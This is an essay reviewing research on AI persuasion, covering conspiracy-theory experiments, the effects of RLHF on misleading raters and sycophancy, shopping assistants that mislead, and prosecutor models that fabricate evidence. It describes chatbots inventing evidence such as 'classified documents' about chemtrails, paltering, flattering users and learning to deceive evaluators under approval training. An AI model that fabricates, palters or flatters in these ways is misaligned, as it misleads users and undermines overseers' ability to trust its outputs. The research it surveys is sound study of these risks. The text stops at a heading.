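AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for this advice, for instance that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length similar. A third read that laptops are "known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

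The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Going by the averages, good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly further, though a small benefit remains possible. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and treat it cautiously. They also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is hard to say how much of any shift the advice caused.

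Two earlier experiments in the same paper suggest that the adviser's reputation mattered little too. People rated a philosopher with a PhD as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to either one persuaded them equally. In the other experiment, AdviceAI first answered some participants' questions with nonsense, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. These participants rated it far lower than others did, but its later advice persuaded them just as much. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and follow it unless something looks wrong.

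Reasons added little in this case but a great deal in the results on information density, and the topics may explain the difference. Anyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so a reader of the bare recommendation could supply the main reason herself. Few people know what a housing policy did to rents in another city, so a chatbot that tells them gives them something new to think about. If readers check only for obvious nonsense, that might also explain why false claims worked as well as true ones, because most false statistics look sensible. But it cannot explain why 37 claims persuaded people more than 12 did, since the shorter replies contained nothing absurd either.

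How much the listener argues back may also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which people discussed questions of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's first opinion. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

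In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, by contrast, it made no difference whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a philosopher. But their participants only read the advice, so a reluctance to argue with machines could not have affected them.

Tomaino's finding suggests another explanation for why the restricted AI lost its lead over the debaters. Participants rated the AI as more human-like when it wrote short messages at a human pace. If they took it for a person more often, they may have argued back more. Nobody had told them what they were talking to, but a 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong sign of an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. But they point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects did not fade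 faster than the humans'. An experiment that told everyone they were talking to an AI, and varied only how many claims it made, would help separate the effect of information from the effect of not arguing back.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

If any campaign can now use a chatbot that persuades better than a champion debater, elections should show some effect. Tadepalli looked for evidence of this after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but admitted that the advertisements had not been very effective. Republican groups did about 90% of the spending, so if the advertisements had worked, Republicans might have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

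Foreign propaganda has done no better, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, none of which had gained a real audience. Some got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Some of this evidence doesn't bear on what the experiments measured. An advertisement is a fixed message, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that fixed messages persuade much less than conversations. Polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI. The evidence on propaganda covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones might be harder to catch.

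A closer match is a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If every voter who replied had moved by 13 points, about as far as the AI moved people in the experiments, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would be only 0.2 points, which no poll could detect. The lack of a swing is therefore what we should expect if chatbots persuade the people who talk to them but very few people talk to them.

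Simon thinks attention is the main obstacle because researchers pay people to listen in an experiment, while a campaign has to find people and hold their interest. That costs money however cheap the text is. Simon quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. If that is right, chatbots make campaigning cheaper but don't transform it.

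Simon also expects it to be hard to change a view that someone already holds. Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The experiments only partly support this. In both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI had larger effects on people who started out opposed, though they also had more room to move. But someone can oppose a policy without caring much about it, and the people who care most may never sign up. Hause Lin and colleagues had AIs argue for candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the conversations shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Researchers had recruited these participants too, however.

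Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. When people got a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate it, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A campaign that talked to a voter in January would therefore have little effect on him by November unless it talked to him again. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

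In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. If the tram's opponents had a chatbot as good as the one Ben used, and he talked to both, their effects might largely cancel out. He might even end up better informed, since each side would have a reason to mention what the other left out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the companies that make the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

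Chatbots may also be persuading people where neither Tadepalli nor Simon would see it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. They start these conversations themselves, so the lack of attention that makes a campaign's text messages fail isn't a problem.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but thinks that researchers understand its ability to persuade much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's definition of persuasion includes many things that an experiment using a ten-minute chat about one policy cannot measure, such as building a relationship with someone or making a topic seem unpleasant to think about. If a chatbot changed regular users' opinions over a year, while also helping them with recipes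 and tax forms, that kind of experiment would not detect the change. Polls would not detect it either if different users' opinions moved in different directions.

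## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The journal *Science* flagged errors in the paper's data in 2026, but the corrected analysis gives about the same figure, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

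The chatbot gave people evidence and they changed their minds, but it argued for only one side. People might have moved just as far for a chatbot that argued the opposite, so this result alone doesn't show that true claims are more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had the same models argue for and against conspiracy theories. They had reasons to expect either side to be more persuasive. True claims have more real evidence behind them, and people can to some extent tell strong arguments from weak ones. But a chatbot arguing for a false claim can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

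### The same model on both sides

In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so that ratings had room to rise or fall. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. After talking with the chatbot, typically for five to ten minutes, participants rated the theory again.

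The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. On average, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points among people who talked to a chatbot arguing for it and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Both chatbots also shifted people's belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

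Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 8% that far. Promotion more often caused small shifts. It seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking convinced a smaller number to give one up.

Participants in this experiment preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with a theory they already thought partly credible. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading ones.

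This preference may not extend to other models. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking side slightly higher. The paper reports this in one sentence and does not reconcile it with its other results.

The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, raising belief by about 12 points when it argued for them and lowering belief by about 13 when it argued against them.

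### A conversation about chemtrails

One participant in the first experiment chose the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. Believers think the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals sprayed on purpose. The participant's first rating was 49%, almost exactly undecided.

The chatbot endorsed the theory at once. It described government spraying programmes, referred to "classified documents", and claimed that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in samples of air. The participant answered that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour. The chatbot then brought up damage to health and the environment and the lack of consent, and echoed the participant's outrage. By the end, the participant wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change" and rated the theory at 99%.

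The chatbot's details resemble things that can justify a belief. A document can be good evidence, but the public can't look up a classified one. Agreement among independent laboratories is better evidence than one laboratory's result. Even if laboratories did find the metals, though, this would prove little, because all three occur naturally in soil and dust. Air samples would contain them whether or not anyone was spraying, so the finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

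Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory then read a notice that the chatbot might have used false or invented information. A second chatbot, which had the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. On average, people in the first experiment ended about 6 points below where they had started.

The notice gave participants an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop trusting what the first chatbot had told them. If the correction had done only that, ratings should have returned to roughly their starting point. They fell below it, probably because of the second chatbot's arguments or participants' annoyance at having been fooled.

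In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking chatbot also went through a correction, and the effect of debunking persisted. False conclusions therefore weakened more than true ones when a second chatbot checked the claims behind them. Outside an experiment, though, people who have just been misled are seldom told so and then given a rebuttal of each false claim.

### An instruction to be truthful

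The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, which Costello and colleagues call a truth constraint. They no longer allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, and told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people but "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The promoting chatbot's claims became more accurate and its effect fell from about 12 points to about 4.6, while the debunking chatbot worked as well as before.

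One reason for the fall is that the chatbot did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

In the remaining 85.2%, the chatbot did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect that the ordinary model had without the constraint, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

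0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the measured 4.6. The paper attributes the fall largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions. By this rough arithmetic, however, about half of the fall came from conversations in which the model did follow them and simply persuaded people less. The model was probably readier to promote theories that have some real evidence behind them, so the weakening might have been greater still if it had promoted them all.

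The constrained chatbot misled people mainly by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It could no longer invent a classified document about chemtrails, but it could still report that laboratories find aluminium in the air and leave out that aluminium is common in soil. Ben's chatbot also paltered when it told him only true things about the tram and left out the cost.

Paltering was common even without the constraint, because most of what the promoting chatbots claimed was accurate. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not much less than the average for all promoting conversations. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim would find little to correct. To see what was wrong,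 they would have to know what the chatbot had left out and whether the true claims supported its conclusion.

### Differences between newer models

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
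|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused to argue for it in another 15.6%, but still promoted it in about one in five. As a result, the people the researchers had assigned it to mislead ended up less convinced of their theory.

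The other three models moved people by 17 to 25 points when debunking, so neither arguing for conspiracy theories nor arguing against them was consistently more persuasive. Claude persuaded people more than Gemini did, and its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Four models are too few to show a pattern, but this fits the earlier finding on information density that the number of claims matters more than how many of them are false.

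Refusals also depend on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Claude did argue for conspiracy theories, which suggests that its safeguards did not treat them as a comparable danger. GPT-5.2 resisted such instructions most of the time, so a company can make a capable model do this, but users cannot tell from the way a chatbot writes whether its maker has done so.

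### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts were mock ones because it would have been unethical to get people to spread conspiracy theories online.

Debunking clearly changed people's willingness to post about their theory more than promotion did. It reduced the share willing to post in favour by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against by 22.2 points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased the share willing to post in favour by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect. Even people whose beliefs did not change after debunking became less willing to post in favour.

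Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false than about believing it, partly because sharing it could damage their reputation. This would help keep false theories out of feeds like Ada's, which can only show what somebody has chosen to post. But a conspiracy theory can be embarrassing to share even if it is true, so the result may reflect an advantage for respectable claims, whether true or not. Repeating the experiment with false claims that sound respectable, such as a wrong figure for the cost of a tram line, would help show whether truth or respectability made the difference.

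### Conspiracy theories about new events

If debunking works because the evidence supports it, it should work badly when hardly any evidence exists yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy talked to a debunking chatbot, read a list of the known facts, or talked to a chatbot about something unrelated.

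Debunking reduced belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and by about 6 points more than the list. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than chatbots had with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

Lower confidence is a reasonable response to a lack of evidence, so this kind of debunking could improve people's beliefs even before anyone knew what had happened. But advice to wait for evidence would also weaken correct suspicions, because a real cover-up and an imaginary one may look much alike early on.

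Debunking had mixed effects on later beliefs. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt were about half as high in the debunking group as among the others. After the Kirk experiment, debunking had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

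### How far the results reach

The two-sided experiments included only people who were unsure. Someone who is certain that the Moon landings were real may be much harder to mislead than someone who is undecided, and a committed believer in a conspiracy theory may be harder to dissuade. The 2024 study found that debunking worked even on deeply held beliefs, but nobody has tested whether chatbots can persuade firm sceptics to believe a conspiracy theory.

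The experiments also can't show how long the promoted beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them within the same session rather than leave participants misled for two months. No group talked about something unrelated, so part of each shift in belief might have occurred anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots arguing for and against the theories, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

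The fact-checker was also a model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100. Earlier research found that its verdicts agree well with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims about secret programmes are harder to check than most, because a low score may mean only that no reliable site mentions the programme. The scores also cover only what a chatbot claimed, so they cannot measure what it left out.

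Finally, conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for falsehoods. One common choice, the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, remains in dispute, so the chatbot promoting it may not have been arguing for a falsehood.

### What users think the chatbot is

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that experiments of this kind mostly ignore what users think they are talking to. One user may see a chatbot as a store of everything people know and read its answers as expert testimony, while another may see it as a mouthpiece for the company that made it and read the same answers as propaganda. Averaging the shift in belief across users hides this difference, so researchers may credit the arguments with an effect that came from the first user's view of the chatbot.

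Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from the transcripts of the 2024 study, especially from people who resisted. Some treated the chatbot as a naive person. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others said that liberals program all chatbots, or refused to argue with a computer. Wardle and colleagues call the first response negative anthropomorphism, or attributing human failings to a machine and dismissing its arguments because of them. They worry that some of these people left more convinced of their theory than before.

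Some of this resistance is the ordinary vigilance about sources that Sperber and colleagues described. A participant who complained that the chatbot trusted official sources too readily was assessing its competence, even if the conclusion was wrong. The same suspicion could protect someone from a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the objection. In an experiment with 955 people, debunking still worked when participants believed the messages came from a person, so the average effect doesn't depend on users knowing they are talking to a machine. But the experiment changed only this one belief about the chatbot, and users hold many others.

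*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot led users to set aside their usual doubts about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did measure one attitude of the kind Wardle and colleagues have in mind, by asking participants before the conversation whether they generally trusted AI. Their answers were among the best predictors of how much their beliefs would shift. Participants with more trust in AI shifted more, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Frequent users of AI shifted less than others, and politics, age and religiosity had no reliable effect.

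## What language models learn when trained for approval

The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories did so because researchers told them to. A model can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it, if its training rewards answers that people approve of. Cleo's chatbot told her that the tram would add £40 to her yearly tax, but the council's figure is £140. Suppose that during training a rater who had no way to look up the figure had preferred a confident wrong answer like this one to a hesitant correct one. RLHF would then have made similar answers more likely.

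### Correct, approved and highly scored

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three measures of an answer. The first is whether it is correct, which experts with unlimited time could usually establish. The second is whether a person approves of it in the few minutes a rater normally has. The third is its score from the reward model, the program that predicts raters' verdicts during training. Training raises this third measure, although developers want correct answers.

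On easy questions, raters mostly approve of answers that are well supported, since any rater can see that a loaf of bread does not need a kilo of salt. When checking an answer would take longer than raters have, they go by signs such as a confident tone, length and agreement with what they already think. A reward model that learns from their verdicts will give high scores to answers that show those signs. Training then makes the signs more common, whether or not the answers have any support.

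A reward model usually learns from comparisons. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the reward model scores each answer so that the difference between the scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. In the most widely used version, a difference of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

### How training magnifies a preference

If training only chased the score, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore also penalise it for moving far from where it started. In theory, the best compromise between the two aims gives each answer a new probability:

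new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is about 2.718 raised to the power x. β sets the strength of the penalty, so the model follows the reward more closely when β is smaller.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give Cleo the right figure or a convincing wrong one, the wrong one scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds were even, so the model now gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. Raters preferred it only 73% of the time, so training has exaggerated their preference. With β at 1, the model would have matched the raters' 73%, and with β at 0.25, it would have given the wrong answer 98% of the time.

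The effect also depends on how often the model gave the right figure before training. If it had done so 99% of the time, the same training with β at 0.5 would raise how often it gave the wrong one from 1% to only about 7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) For a question that reveals a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more likely exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher among the agreeing answers, with each answer weighted by how likely the model was to give it before training. If training changes the model only slightly, comparing the two groups' average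 rewards is enough.

Strong training can increase sycophancy even when gentle training reduces it. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreeing and correcting answers start out equally likely. Every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is superb flattery, scores 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3. Gentle training, with β at 5, lowers their share slightly, from 50% to 47%. Strong training, with β at 0.5, raises it to 85%, because the exponential gives the rare superb answer far more weight. A developer who tried gentle training first would see sycophancy fall and might not expect it to rise under stronger training.

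Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and reduced it on the others. Approval training should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most of these questions, but more sycophantic on the rest.

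Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. In the two-answer example, the penalty would be 1 if the wrong figure were also the one Cleo expected. They prove that this remedy changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The remedy also requires developers to recognise, during training, which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them, which is hard when a false belief is only implied.

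### The dispute over misleading raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training leads people to approve wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

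The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of exactly this kind of argument and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

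| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers with wrong answers. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas before they had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Their faulty programs passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' answers.

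Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). When they repeated the training on passages, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause seemed to be that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and for 86% to 88% of the questions it was not. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could not have recognised the right answer and had almost nothing to reward except how convincing the argument sounded.

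Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both models. They also switched to a newer model that could handle long texts and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. To check whether the newer model explained the difference, they brought back the shortened passages and again withheld the text from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full passage. But even in this run accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern must also have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

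The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training.

Wen and colleagues answered that widely used training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may well do the same. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters without time to check a long document. Earlier studies had also withheld passages from their judges. Wen and colleagues still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

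This is a fair point about raters in general, who often cannot check what they approve, but it is a weaker defence of the experiment. The paper never mentioned that the reward model lacked the passage, and the judges in the earlier studies had other help. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the hurried people it stood in for. No amount of training could teach a model that receives a tenth of a story to find the right answer, so its position also differs from that of a capable model facing a hard question.

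The results with human evaluators still hold for the models they judged. People approved more wrong answers after this training, although nobody had set out to make the models misleading. When training cannot reward correctness, it can reward being convincing instead, and a model that learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly can also convince people. But the study no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

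The correction covers only the general reward model, but the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% came from the task-specific one, which also lacked the passage. Nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to evaluators, either. That model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more convincing as its accuracy improved. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how much normal training leads models to act on it.

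### Assistants that please shoppers

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models trained with RLHF to satisfy shoppers immediately in a simulated marketplace. A shopper asks for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and can see only the prices. Depending on the case, the assistant's data shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unknown.

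| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

By these figures, the assistant's claims became much less informative after RLHF. Before training, it was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature for a product that had it as for one that lacked it; afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. Leaving aside the cases with no information, a shopper who began at even odds should have been 88% confident that a product had the feature if the original assistant claimed it, but only 59% confident if the trained one did. Yet evaluators preferred the trained assistant, giving the top rating to more than 80% of its responses.

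Training might have left the model unable to tell which products had the feature. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the same fact and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then measured how far its claims to shoppers followed those probabilities:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims, and the bars mean that the sign of r is ignored. The index is near 0 when the claims consistently match the probabilities or consistently contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The probabilities are an indirect measure, but they suggest that the trained model could often still identify the right option and told the shopper something else.

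Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, did the most damage after training. For example, an assistant might truthfully praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of what shoppers ended up with. The loss from paltering nearly doubled after training, while the loss from unsupported claims hardly changed. Paltering also became much more common.

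The effect was far smaller in other settings. The various forms of misleading language increased by about 4% to 10% on a set of 2,400 situations with many kinds of assistant and on another set about politics. The marketplace probably shows approval training near its worst, because the shopper cannot check anything and the model is rewarded for pleasing her immediately.

### Training to win over an audience

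Companies could also train models directly on whether an audience likes what they write. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. An audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between two versions of each text, and training made the model more likely to write like the chosen version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

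El and Zou report that training increased harmful content in nine out of ten cases. Their most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but this was a rise from only 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The same training reduced the share in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. Disinformation in campaign statements rose for both models, from 5.70% to 7.23% for Qwen. The invented details were often small. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the news report gave at least 78, and one pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

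Real people also preferred the trained model's writing, at least for Llama's sales pitches, where they chose it over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation can't explain much of this preference, because it rose only from 2.28% of pitches before training to 2.60% after. Most of the added appeal must have come from other improvements in salesmanship. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions would promote text written this way, most of which would be accurate.

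Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion more directly and got much more fabrication. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A model playing the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and made three speeches to a juror, played by another model. The juror replied to each speech and gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could count any factual claim that the list did not support as fabricated.

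The neutral juror began with a 50% probability of guilt and the stubborn juror with 10%. Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the stubborn juror's probability by 49 points. After 100 rounds of training, it raised it by 86 points, to 96%. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained model fabricated something in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. It also fabricated more when the researchers had it sell a house or give nutrition advice, two tasks it had not trained on.

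One of the cases was the trial of Francis Smith, indicted for murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence described the rumours, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothes. A prosecutor model added that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The claim sounds like something from a court record, and a juror has no obvious reason to doubt it.

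Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's estimate. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, so the model could have earned a high reward without inventing evidence, but the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from fabrication.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications by showing each model invented claims along with the evidence and asking whether the claims were true. The models got worse at this as training went on, and did worse still when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor. Some of the fabrications were therefore errors that the model would have repeated if asked directly. The shopping assistant, by contrast, had mostly stopped reporting information that it could still give.

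The researchers tried several ways to reduce fabrication and other unacceptable tactics, such as pressuring the juror to change its belief.

- Instructions that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics helped a little at first, but training for persuasion soon undid the benefit. The models' written reasoning sometimes listed the forbidden tactics before their speeches used them.
- Showing the models the speeches from 614 clean games before training also helped only for a while, though speeches by the stronger GPT-5.4 mini left some lasting improvement.
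- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by more than half. It worked better against pressure than against false or distorted claims, and the models became much less persuasive than they had under unrestricted training.
- Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

The best compromise combined the instructions, the clean speeches by GPT-5.4 mini and the penalty. It cut unacceptable tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, and reduced persuasiveness less than the penalty did without those speeches. Detection training failed to stop falsehoods because the reward still favoured them. This matters because developers might hope that a model which recognises falsehoods will stop producing them.

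The juror was a Qwen model, which limits what the experiment can show about people. A line like "I urge you to update your belief" may work on a program built to follow instructions but puzzle a human juror. No defence lawyer was there to point out that a claim was not in evidence. The same model also identified the fabrications, so its blind spots could affect both the reward and the count. The figure of six per game reflects what this juror would accept, and real audiences may be stricter, though the experiments on conspiracy theories showed that invented evidence can move people too.

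### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

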